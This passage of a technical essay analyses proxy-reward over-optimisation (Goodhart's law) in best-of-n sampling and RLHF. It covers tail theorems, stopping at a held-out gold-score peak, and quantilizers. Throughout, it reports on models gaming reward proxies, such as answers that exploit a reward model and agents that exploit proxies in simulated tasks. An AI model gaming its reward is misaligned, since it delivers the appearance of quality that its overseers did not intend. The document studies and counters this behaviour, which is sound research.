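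Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. KL divergence is an average of logarithms. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the average first and the logarithm afterwards, so it doesn't shrink a huge multiplier on a rare output before averaging. The two retrained models above have Rényi divergences of about 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the more extreme exploit now gets the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected proxy reward finite when tails fall like exp(−x^θ), including the heavy ones with θ below 1. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement than KL did. The proof bounds the expected proxy reward but doesn't show that this reward reflects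 true value.

### None, benign, weak and strong

Returning to the average is only one of several ways selection can disappoint. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes as the selection threshold rises.

| Outcome | Correlation between score and true value above the bar | Expected true value above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| None | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
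| Benign | fades to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | not specified | stays below its maximum |
| Strong | not specified | falls to its minimum |

Independent normal value and error give the benign outcome. Among candidates above a very high bar, the score says almost nothing about who is better, yet the whole group is excellent. (As written, the condition for "none" also admits this case, because a correlation can stay positive while it fades.)

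The labels have changed meaning between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classified outcomes by the correlation alone, calling them weak if it goes to zero and strong if it turns negative. They also added an "infinite" case, in which expected true value falls without limit. Their example of a strong effect has a bounded true value and a power-law error. Expected true value rises, drops sharply, then settles at the average, so the effect would count as weak under the later table.

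The negative correlation in that example has a simple cause. Under a power law, the further out an error has to be, the more it tends to overshoot. If the error's density falls like x^−β, candidates worth v that clear a high bar m score on average

m + (m − v)/(β − 2).

Worse candidates, those with lower v, needed bigger errors to clear the bar, and they clear it by more on average. Choosing the top scorer among the accepted candidates therefore favours the worse ones.

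### When the error depends on true value

The theorems about a rising selection threshold assume that error is independent of true value, and real proxies seem to violate this assumption. The reward model scores that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, so they attribute the fall in gold scores that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured to dependence between error and true value.

Dependence can do harm even when everything is normal. If V and X are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected true value above a high bar m is about

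m × (variance of V + covariance of V and X)/(variance of S).

They assume that V varies more than X, which guarantees a positive result. Without that assumption, the sign can flip. If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, expected true value drops by a quarter of a point for each point the score rises, from the first bit of selection onwards, even though neither V nor X has a heavy tail.

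The size of the error can also vary with true value while its average stays at zero. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are normal but noisier at some true values than at others, very high scores come from candidates at the noisiest true values. At a large score s, differences in the error's spread change the log-probability in proportion to s², while differences in true value change it only in proportion to s. If the worst candidates are the noisiest, strong selection therefore picks candidates with lower true value than a random draw would. In their simulations, this happened within 512 candidates.

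*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the trouble starts when answers are simply right or wrong. Let right answers have normal scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy rises and then falls, with a turnover at roughly

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

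With means one point apart and σ_c = 1, the turnover comes at about 23 candidates if σ_w is 1.4 and at about 270,000 if σ_w is 1.2. All of these scores are light-tailed, and a small difference in spread determines whether the reversal matters.

More accurate scores can even make selection less effective. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 for candidates worth between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. If every candidate had the noisy error, harder selection would raise the expected true value without limit. But because candidates worth more than 1 are measured perfectly, they get no lucky errors, and almost all very high scores go to candidates in the noisy range. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true value as 0. It should be 1, because the highest scores come increasingly from candidates worth close to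 1, but their point holds because the gain is still capped.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which a lighter tail appears to be worse. True value is exponential with mean 1. Given a true value v, the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−v[(x/η)^(b−1) − 1]),

where η is the smallest possible error, which sets its scale, and b sets the shape of its tail. Good candidates nearly always have errors close to η, and only poor ones get very large errors. Averaging over v gives P(X > x) = (η/x)^(b−1), a power law that is lighter for larger b. Among candidates with errors above x, true value is again exponential, now with mean (η/x)^(b−1). At a very high bar m the score is almost all error, so

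expected true value above m ≈ (η/m)^(b−1).

With η = 1 and a bar of 100, that is 1 in 10,000 for b = 3 and 1 in 100 million for b = 5. True value falls towards its minimum of zero, faster under the lighter tail. This is the strong outcome, which independence rules out.

The comparison holds the bar fixed, though, and far fewer candidates clear it when the tail is lighter. The same formula gives both the expected true value and the share of candidates above the bar. So in the limit, accepting the top share p yields an expected true value of about p for either tail.

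At moderate bars, the lighter tail (b = 5) gives the better result. For a bar of 10, direct calculation gives an expected true value of about 5.6 for b = 5 and about 0.14 for b = 3, because with the lighter tail more than half of those who clear the bar do so on merit. The lighter tail gives the worse result only above a bar of about 23, which about one candidate in 280,000 clears when b = 5. This example shows that dependence can make a harmless limit harmful, but the limit may describe a level of selection that nobody reaches.

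### Limits and finite numbers of candidates

We can test the tail rule on the running example. The error there is a mixture of two normal distributions and is independent of true value, so the example meets every condition of the light-tail theorem. The outcome is benign under the classification above, so a chooser who followed the rule would select as hard as possible.

The theorem is correct that expected true value eventually passes any level, but no one will ever draw enough candidates to benefit. The posterior mean falls from about 1.9 to below 0.1 and returns to 1.9 only near a score of 190, which about one candidate in 10^81 reaches. Under best-of-n, expected true value would be about 0.4 with a million candidates and about 0.5 with a billion, compared with about 1.33 at the peak.

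The rule can also mislead in the opposite direction. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with errors from the Student t family, which are all heavy-tailed but get closer to normal as a parameter called the degrees of freedom increases. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, true value started to fall within 512 candidates at all six levels of correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, so someone who held back because the error was heavy-tailed would have given up real gains. In theory, true value eventually returns to the average at a rate of n^(−1/30), a factor that has shrunk only to about 0.81 at 512 candidates.

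Both failures have the same explanation. Best-of-n depends mainly on roughly the top 1/n of scores, while its limit as n grows depends on scores beyond the reach of any fixed n. Gui and colleagues show that if two proxies agree everywhere except in the top share δ of scores, their expected true values under best-of-n differ by at most nδ times the range of true value. For best-of-64, the top one in 100,000 scores can change the result by no more than about 0.06% of that range. If the error of the badly measured 1% in the running example were heavy-tailed but looked normal out to a few standard deviations, the turning point would hardly move, while the limit of expected true value would change from infinity to zero.

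A stricter condition gives a guarantee for every n. If the error is independent of true value and its log density is concave everywhere, not just in the tail, the posterior mean never falls as the score rises. Gui and colleagues show that expected true value under best-of-n then never falls as n grows. The running example fails this condition between its narrow and wide components, at scores that a few hundred candidates will reach. But checking concavity everywhere requires knowing much of the noise model, which the tail rule was meant to avoid.

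Attempts to derive a stopping point from the limit results have been rough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who acknowledge that their analysis is mostly asymptotic, suggest that accepting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. The formula puts the smallest share at about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and about the top 14% for 0.99. In the running example, where the correlation is about 0.58, it gives about 141%, which rules out any selection, although the best bar there admits a little over 2% of candidates. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a more recent attempt, adjusts selection to an estimate of the tail of the proxy scores.

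*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The theorems support part of this, since knowing the class of the tail isn't enough to locate that point, but they don't show that other information would also be insufficient. In the running example, anyone who knows the full noise model can calculate, before drawing any candidates, that the point is near 50 candidates.

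A limit theorem is most useful to someone with a fixed budget of candidates when the error is independent and heavy-tailed and true value has a much lighter tail. The expected true value of the selected candidate must then return to the average as the number of candidates, n, grows, so if selection helps at all, some finite n is best. The theorem does not determine whether that n is 10 or 10 billion. Light-tailed error does not make it safe to use the whole budget, because expected true value may fall over a long range of n before the eventual gains appear.

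## The case for stopping when a held-out measure of true value peaks

A chooser who can measure the true value of some candidates can find the best n by experiment instead of deriving it from the tail of the error. They try several values of n, measure the true value of the candidates selected at each, and use the n with the highest average. The candidates should be held out, meaning they were not used to build the proxy. This procedure needs no noise model because the measured averages already include the effect of the errors, whether those are heavy-tailed, depend on true value or come from a small unreliable group.

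The gold measure doesn't have to be perfect to show where to stop. If it overrates every candidate by the same amount, the whole curve moves up and its peak stays at the same n. The peak can move only if its error changes as selection gets stronger.

### The whole curve from one pool

One way to measure the curve is to run best-of-n many times at each n and average the gold values of the winners, which OpenAI describes as the naive approach. Gao and colleagues instead used an estimator from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) that reuses one scored pool for every n and has lower variance.

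Suppose the pool has N candidates, ranked from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let g_i be the gold value of the candidate at rank i. Imagine picking n of them at random, without replacement, and keeping the top scorer. Candidate i wins if the group contains it and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such groups out of C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging over every possible group gives

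estimate for best-of-n = Σ g_i × C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), summed over i from n to N.

Take a pool of four whose gold values, from the lowest proxy score to the highest, are 0, 1, 3 and 1.

| n | Weights on the four candidates | Estimated true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | about 1.67 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |

Four gold measurements produced the whole curve, which peaks at n = 2. But the estimates for large n depend on very few candidates. With a pool of 1,000, the estimate for best-of-50 is about as precise as an average of 40 equally weighted measurements, while the estimate for best-of-500 is only as precise as an average of three. The pool should therefore be many times larger than any n the chooser is considering.

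A chooser can score the whole pool with the proxy and take gold measurements only near the top, because for best-of-16 and above, about 99% of the weight falls on the top quarter of the pool. In the running example, this also makes the badly measured 1% much easier to find. Among 1,000 candidates, about 16 score above 3.2, and about four of those are badly measured. Sixteen candidates picked at random would have only about a 15% chance of including a badly measured one.

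For language models, whoever chooses n must also average over many prompts, because the curve for a single prompt is erratic. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer selected from 10 candidates was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The answer selected from 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the one selected from 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55. Someone tuning n on this riddle alone would conclude that 30,000 candidates were better than 10.

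### Solving for the best n

Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by solving an equation with their algorithm, HedgeTune. The algorithm requires candidates with both proxy and gold scores.

1. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so this loses nothing.
2. Pair each percentile with its gold score to get r(u), the true value at that percentile.
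3. Write the expected true value under best-of-n as the integral of r(u) × n u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, since n u^(n−1) is the density of the winner's percentile.
4. Treat n as a continuous number and set the derivative to zero:

∫ r(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n−1) du = 0.

5. Replace the integral with a sum over the sample, solve for n numerically and round to a whole number.

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. For n = 50, the dividing line is at the 98th percentile. A slightly larger n moves weight from candidates below the line to those above it. The equation therefore holds when the weighted average value of candidates above the line equals that of candidates below it.

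Khalaf and colleagues checked the method on a case with an exact answer, in which r(u) is proportional to u^12(1 − u). True value is greatest at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The expected true value under best-of-n is then proportional to

n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)],

which is largest at n = 12 and n = 13, with an exact tie. If the best possible candidate is worth 1, a random one is worth about 0.19, the best of 12 about 0.68 and the best of 100 about 0.27. HedgeTune recovered the correct peak.

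The same approach can tune soft best-of-n. With the number of candidates fixed, the chooser selects harder until gold score and proxy percentile are, on average, no longer positively correlated within a pool, weighting each candidate by its chance of being picked. This version was harder to solve because the single-peak theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n and the standard estimates were numerically unstable. Khalaf and colleagues also propose "Best-of-Poisson", which draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra candidates with mean μ. Since μ can take any positive value, it gives finer control than a whole number n. Its KL divergence is within about 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average proxy percentile.

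Their synthetic experiment used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and the altered proxy described earlier, which reversed the order of the best answers. True reward was the probability that the selected answer beat a random one by at least 10%. Even when the alteration affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when there were about 50 or more candidates.

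A second experiment used proxies that had learned their errors from data. Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models of 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold model, in some cases flipping 25% of the labels. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reversals were more pronounced with flipped labels and with less training data. When true reward rose and then fell, the tuned methods reached the peak, and soft best-of-n stayed almost level afterwards. In other runs, true reward fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

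These experiments needed gold scores for about 10 million answers, which was possible only because the gold measure was another model. But calibration only has to be done once if the proxy and the source of candidates stay the same. The estimated stopping point doesn't have to be exact either if the curve is fairly flat near its peak, as it is in the running example.

Stopping at the best n still loses value that correcting the scores by shrinkage would recover. In principle, HedgeTune's pairs of percentiles and gold scores could supply that correction too, since r(u) is the expected true value at each percentile. The chooser would pick the candidate with the highest estimated r(u). However, this requires a detailed estimate of r(u) at the top, where data are scarcest. In the running example, r(u) peaks at a score that fewer than one candidate in 200 exceeds. Finding the best n requires only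 weighted averages over a wider range.

### When the curve has more than one peak

HedgeTune looks for a single solution because it relies on a theorem that, for any bounded true value, the best-of-n curve changes direction at most once. The running example already cast doubt on that theorem, and its proof in Khalaf and colleagues' appendix contains an error.

The proof starts from the slope of the curve, which is the average of r(u)(1/n + ln u) over the winner's percentile u. If r(u) is never negative, this product changes sign once as u increases, from negative to positive. The proof then applies Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem, by which averaging a fixed function over densities like those of best-of-n cannot produce more sign changes, as n varies, than the function itself has. But the function here is not fixed, because the point where 1/n + ln u crosses zero changes with n.

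The argument must fail because it would rule out the reversals it is meant to explain, including the exact example above. Karlin's theorem also preserves the order of the signs when the number of sign changes stays the same. If the theorem applied here, the slope could change only from negative to positive, so the curve could never rise and then fall.

A counterexample confirms that the conclusion is wrong as well. Let

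r(u) = 1 + cos(c ln(−ln u)),

which always lies between 0 and 2. If u is the winner's percentile, −ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. Averaging r(u) over that distribution gives

expected true value = 1 + Re[Γ(1 + ic) n^(−ic)],

where Γ is the gamma function and Re takes the real part. Since n^(−ic) = cos(c ln n) − i sin(c ln n), the curve oscillates forever as ln n increases. With c = 2, it has peaks of about 1.15 near n = 25 and n = 570, with a low of about 0.85 near n = 119. True value in this example is highest around the top 4% and the top 0.2% of proxy scores, and lowest around the top 19% and the top 0.9%.

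Karlin's theorem does give a correct result when applied to r(u) − k, where k is a constant that doesn't depend on n. If r(u) rises to one peak and then falls, it crosses any level k at most twice, first upwards and then downwards. The best-of-n curve has the same property at every level, so it also has at most one peak. This guarantee needs true value to be single-peaked in the proxy percentile. The running example fails this condition because true value slowly rises again at extreme scores.

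Without that condition, a local search can stop at the wrong peak. Suppose candidates between the 90th and 98th percentiles of proxy score are worth 1, those above the 99.8th percentile are worth 2 and all others are worth nothing. The expected value of best-of-n peaks at about 0.63 near n = 24, falls to about 0.49 near n = 90, then climbs to about 1.73 at n = 1,000. Someone who raised n until the measured value dropped would stop near 24 and miss most of the available gain.

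HedgeTune's equation holds at a minimum of true reward as well as at a maximum, so solving it on a curve that falls and then rises could return the worst n instead of the best. With some of Khalaf and colleagues' trained proxies, true reward fell or stayed flat over small and moderate n and then rose suddenly, a pattern they call "reward grokking".

With best-of-n, the chooser can avoid both problems by using the subset-average estimator to compute the curve at every n up to the largest they can use, and taking the highest point. This works however many peaks the curve has. It can't detect a peak at an n larger than the pool, but the chooser couldn't use that n anyway.

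### Forecasting the peak from weak selection

Measuring gold values at high selection strengths is expensive, so it would help to predict the peak from weaker selection. Gao and colleagues found simple formulas that fit their gold scores well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and set the reference model's average gold score to zero. Then

- for best-of-n, gold score = d(a − bd);
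- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method of selection. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It falls back to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The reinforcement learning formula for the gold score cannot hold for very weak selection, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

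The chooser can forecast the peak for best-of-n by measuring gold scores at a few small values of n, fitting a and b, and converting the peak, d = a/(2b), into a number of candidates. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 candidates.

Gao and colleagues provide good evidence for the formula in the setting where they developed it, having tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer can estimate the peak for a proxy of a new size. Replacing the model that wrote the answers with one five times larger barely changed the KL divergence at the peak. If that holds more widely, a developer who upgrades the answering model may not need to recalibrate from scratch.

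But the forecast is sensitive to small errors in the constants. In the example above, overestimating a/b by 10% moves the predicted peak from about 147 candidates to about 340, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with d².

The larger risk is that the formula has the wrong shape for the proxy. In the running example, a least-squares fit to the expected true values for best-of-2, 4, 8 and 16 predicts a peak at around 100 nats, but the actual peak is at about 3. Adding best-of-32 lowers the prediction only to about 34 nats. Small pools rarely contain a badly measured candidate, so even perfect measurements at small n show little sign that true value will later fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to answers moving steadily away from the proxy's training data, and a fall with that cause shows signs earlier.

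They also advise caution about extrapolating to more capable systems. Their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they expect the formulas may break down for models that are. Forecasts from these formulas can suggest where to measure next, but they are a poor reason to select harder than anyone has measured.

### Stopping a training run

When a developer trains a model on a proxy's scores, selection strength grows with each training step. The developer can save checkpoints (copies of the model at regular intervals), measure each one on held-out prompts, and keep the best. Unlike the best-of-n curve, the training curve appears only as the run proceeds, so the developer must judge whether a decline is temporary. Training for too long wastes computing power but does no lasting harm if the best checkpoint is saved.

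In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a run of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to answer medical questions. The proxy was a small model, GPT-4o-mini, which checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as clear language or a particular fact. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, use rubrics written by physicians to grade Qwen's answers to a separate set of questions. This gold judge cost about 20 times as much as the proxy, too much to use at every step.

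Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The last 360 steps, from 240 to 600, therefore made the model worse. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell about 21 points by step 600.

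Yang and colleagues tested a different remedy, dropout, which removes a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model cannot rely on any one criterion. Dropping half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 31.2% and 67.5%, though these figures are slightly too high because each is the highest of many noisy readings. Dropout mostly slowed the decline. It raised the science peak by about two points and had little effect on the medical peak. A developer who can regularly measure the gold score would therefore gain more from stopping than from dropout, and could use both.

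*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic stopping rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared computers. The rule ends a job when its score on a held-out evaluation falls twice in a row. It then keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to other jobs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator with 200 jobs, about 80% of which trained a model on a learned proxy. In 60% of those, the simulated evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell, while in the rest it kept improving. EvalStop, using an evaluation after every 15% of training, stopped 99.3% of the declining jobs, and 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were declining. It cut the planned computing by 9.9% and the average completion time by 9.4%.

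Two simpler rules were worse at identifying which jobs would decline. Stopping every proxy-trained job halfway saved 46.5% of the planned computing, but only 57% of the jobs it stopped were going to decline. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught just 38% of the declining jobs, because the loss levelled off at about the same time whether or not a job was going to decline. The training loss measures progress on the proxy, so it contains little information about when true value peaks.

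The savings depend heavily on how often the platform evaluates each job.

| Evaluation interval (share of training) | Planned computing avoided |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

With evaluations at 30%, 60% and 90% of training, a job whose score peaks after the halfway point is almost finished before the score can fall twice. Requiring more declines also leaves less time to stop early. At the standard 15% interval, EvalStop stopped 93 jobs when it waited for two declines but only 2 when it waited for four. Frequent evaluation increases the risk of false alarms, which these savings don't account for, because each extra evaluation is another chance for noise to look like a decline. Zhang and colleagues don't report false alarms separately for each interval.

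All of these results come from artificial training curves that either have one clear peak or keep improving. The simulation therefore tests whether the rule finds a peak of the expected kind, not whether real runs have such peaks. A real curve that dipped and recovered, as some of Khalaf and colleagues' curves did under best-of-n, could make the rule stop at the wrong point. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is to replay the rule on real training records.

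A KL penalty can work as a form of early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty only made the score converge sooner. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a developer who already measures gold scores can stop at the same point without a penalty.

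Instead of stopping, a developer can spend new gold labels on retraining the proxy and then continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same for each new proxy and that the distances d add up. Splitting a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages, each with a fresh proxy, then gives a gold score of

d(a − b log d + b log k).

Under this formula, both the distance at the peak and the gold score there are k times as large. They cannot grow without limit, because the formula fails for very short stages. But the formula shows that a measured peak is specific to a particular proxy and that a developer may be able to move it.

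### A stopping signal without gold labels

Some developers cannot afford even periodic gold measurements. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, offer a warning signal that needs none during training. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, and its training favours keeping only information that helps to predict human preferences. The detector compares the numbers for the current model's answers with those for answers written before reinforcement learning began:

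1. It calculates the mean and covariance of the original answers' numbers.
2. It measures each new answer's squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean, which is a distance that allows for how much each number usually varies and how the numbers vary together.
3. It calculates how unlikely such a large distance would be if the new answer came from the original distribution, which it assumes to be roughly normal.
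4. It reports the share of new answers for which this probability is below a threshold such as 1%.

If the answers had not changed, about 1% would fall below that threshold. In tests on four language models, the share below it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs with an ordinary reward model. The outliers tended to be answers that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the proxy, for example by being repetitive or overly cautious. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping when the share jumps.

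The signal measures how unusual the answers have become, so a model that learned a new and better way of answering could also produce outliers. Whether outliers match bad answers also depends on the reward model, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal numbers did not reliably match the answers GPT-4 had flagged. A developer would still need some gold measurements to learn what level of the signal marks the peak for a new task.

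## The case for a cap fixed in advance

Gold measurements are a poor way to learn about rare harms. If one candidate in 10,000 would cause a disaster, a held-out sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A chooser can instead cap selection in advance, at a level where the consequences would be tolerable for any error the proxy might plausibly have. Setting this cap doesn't require a noise model or a measured peak, but the chooser does have to know how much harm the reference model does without selection and how much more they would accept.

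### Choosing at random from the top share

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a rule in 2015 and called it a quantilizer. It ranks the reference model's possible outputs by proxy score and samples from the top share q, keeping their relative probabilities under the reference model. With q = 1, the rule ignores the score and simply samples from the reference model. As q falls towards zero, it approaches picking the highest-scoring output.

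Let b(a) be the reference model's probability of option a, P(a) the quantilizer's probability, and h(a) the harm that option would do, which is never negative. The quantilizer divides the probabilities in the top share by q and sets the rest to zero, so

P(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every option a,

and therefore

expected harm = Σ P(a)h(a) ≤ Σ b(a)h(a)/q = (1/q) × expected harm without selection.

The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds for any errors in the proxy, including errors that have heavy tails, depend on true value, or come from someone who designed the proxy to favour harmful options.

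Best-of-n has the same bound with n in place of 1/q, because it multiplies the probability of any option by at most n.

Suppose the reference model produces something harmful once in 10,000 draws. A quantilizer with q = 1% then does so at most once in 100 draws, and reaches that rate only if every harmful option scores in the top 1%. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. Best-of-100 also picks something harmful slightly less than once in 100 times, even if every harmful candidate scores above every harmless one. With 100,000 candidates scored that way, the winner would almost certainly be harmful. To guarantee harm at most once in 1,000 draws, a chooser should set q to at least 10%.

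MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that quantilizers are the best of all rules with this guarantee. All the harm might lie in a single option, and the chooser doesn't know which, so a rule that meets the bound for every possible pattern of harm can give no option more than 1/q times its reference probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit by giving the top options their full allowance until the probabilities add up to one. When 1/q is 100, its pick has an average percentile of 99.5, compared with about 99.0 for best-of-100.

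The guarantee depends on the random draw. Someone who accepts any option above a minimum score has no such bound, because the one they take may be extreme. Critics of "good enough" rules for AI systems similarly argue that a system told to reach a modest target might do it by building another system that maximises without limit. If the reference model would delegate in this way once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% would do so at most once in 10,000.

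### What the bound requires

The bound is only as good as the reference model. If harm occurs once in 50 draws without selection, a q of 1% gives an upper limit of two harmful outcomes per draw, which rules nothing out. The chooser also has to know the base rate, and it takes about 30,000 draws without a harmful one to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. MIRI suggests a reference model in which each action's probability is how likely a person would be to take it. Such a model at least has a long record of human behaviour behind it. How much harm is acceptable is a separate judgement that can't be derived from a theorem.

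Even a familiar reference model can be a bad starting point if ordinary actions have very large consequences, good and bad. Suppose its average harm is 50 and its average benefit is 60, in the same units, a balance people might reasonably accept. A quantilizer with q = 1% could raise the average harm to 5,000, and the benefit might not rise to match.

Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Suppose a six-digit lock must stay shut, and a reference model that presses digits at random opens it once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 10%, applied to each press separately, always takes the top-scoring digit of the ten. If the proxy favours the right digits, the quantilizer opens the lock on every attempt, because each press makes the right digit 10 times as likely and six factors of 10 multiply to a million. If the quantilizer instead treats the whole six-digit entry as one option,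 the same q allows at most 10 openings in a million attempts. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions, using the standard model of Markov decision processes (MDPs), and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the resulting policy.

Limiting harm also doesn't by itself guarantee true value. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's result to cover this. Suppose that under the reference model the proxy overrates options by at most k on average, and that it never underrates any option by more than c. Then a quantilizer satisfies

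expected true value ≥ expected score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

With q = 10% and k = 0.05, the guaranteed true value is 0.5 below the expected score if the proxy never underrates anything, but 9.5 below if it can underrate an option by 1. Underrating matters because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, so k can be small even when some overestimates are large. If errors have no limit in either direction, as in the running example, Carey shows that only a blind draw from the reference model has any guarantee. If the proxy can underrate without limit but overrates by a bounded amount, the best guarantee comes from either pure maximisation or a blind draw, and a quantilizer in between has a weaker guarantee than the better of the two.

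Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the reference:

- driving a car up a hill, where the proxy rewarded being far to the right instead of finishing quickly;
- moving a one-legged robot forward, where the proxy rewarded leaning forward;
- playing video pinball, where the proxy was the game's score and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

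A system trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers got more true reward than it did. The quantilizers beat plain imitation of the human players, with no selection on the proxy, only in the robot task, and there only q = 1% made a substantial difference. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The quantilizers were small networks trained to copy the best-scoring human attempts, so imperfect copying may explain some of the shortfall.

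### More candidates under a fixed cap

Someone choosing from a finite pool doesn't know exactly where the top share of the reference model's outputs begins. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give a version that works from a pool. It draws N candidates, ranks them by proxy score, and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 64, a pool of 64 gives ordinary best-of-64, and a pool of 6,400 gives a random pick from the top 100.

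They derive this rule by maximising the expected proxy score minus a penalty on any probability above a cap of M times the reference model's. If the penalty is as large as the highest possible score, exceeding the cap never raises this objective. The exact solution is then the reference model restricted to its top 1/M by score, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

Their Theorem 5 measures performance by win rate, the chance that the returned answer is truly better than a random one from the reference model, with ties counting half. It compares the rule with any target model that produces only outputs the reference model could also produce. Scores and true rewards must lie within a fixed range. Up to a constant factor, the rule's win rate then falls short of the target's by at most

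E_M + Mε + 1/N.

Here E_M is the total amount by which the target's probabilities exceed M times the reference model's, and ε is the share of random pairs that the proxy puts in the wrong order (again with ties counting half). A larger M lets the rule come closer to a target that gives some responses much more probability than the reference model does, but it also gives the proxy's mistakes more weight.

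N appears only in the last term, which shrinks as the pool grows. The proof uses the same ratio as the bound on harm. Each of the N candidates has a probability of at most M/N of being returned, so no output can become more than M times as probable as it was before selection. Under best-of-N, that factor would be N and would grow with every extra candidate, whereas here extra candidates only improve the estimate of where the top share begins.

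Rounding can still cause small losses. With M = 64, going from 64 candidates to 65 means picking from the top two instead of taking the top one, and the average percentile drops from about 98.5 to about 97.7. Making the pool size a multiple of M avoids this. Sriraman and Block state that the rule's output distribution differs from the exact top share by at most 1/N in total variation. This is too strong, because at N = M the rule is best-of-M, whose winner falls outside the top 1/M more than a third of the time. The theorem needs the 1/N bound only for the win rate, where it is correct.

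In the running example, the cap matters far more than the pool size. The middle column below assumes a very large pool.

| Cap (M) | Average true value, random pick from the top 1/M | Average true value, best-of-M |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 1.32 | about 1.17 |
| 64 | about 1.42 | about 1.33 |
| 256 | about 0.50 | about 0.89 |
| 1,024 | about 0.18 | about 0.24 |

With M at 64, a chooser can draw a million candidates and still expect about 1.42. With M at 256, a random pick from the top 1/256 does much worse than best-of-256, because about five in six of the candidates there belong to the badly measured 1%. Best-of-256 does better because it sometimes returns a candidate from further down. Fixing M stops additional candidates from doing harm, but setting it too high does harm from the start.

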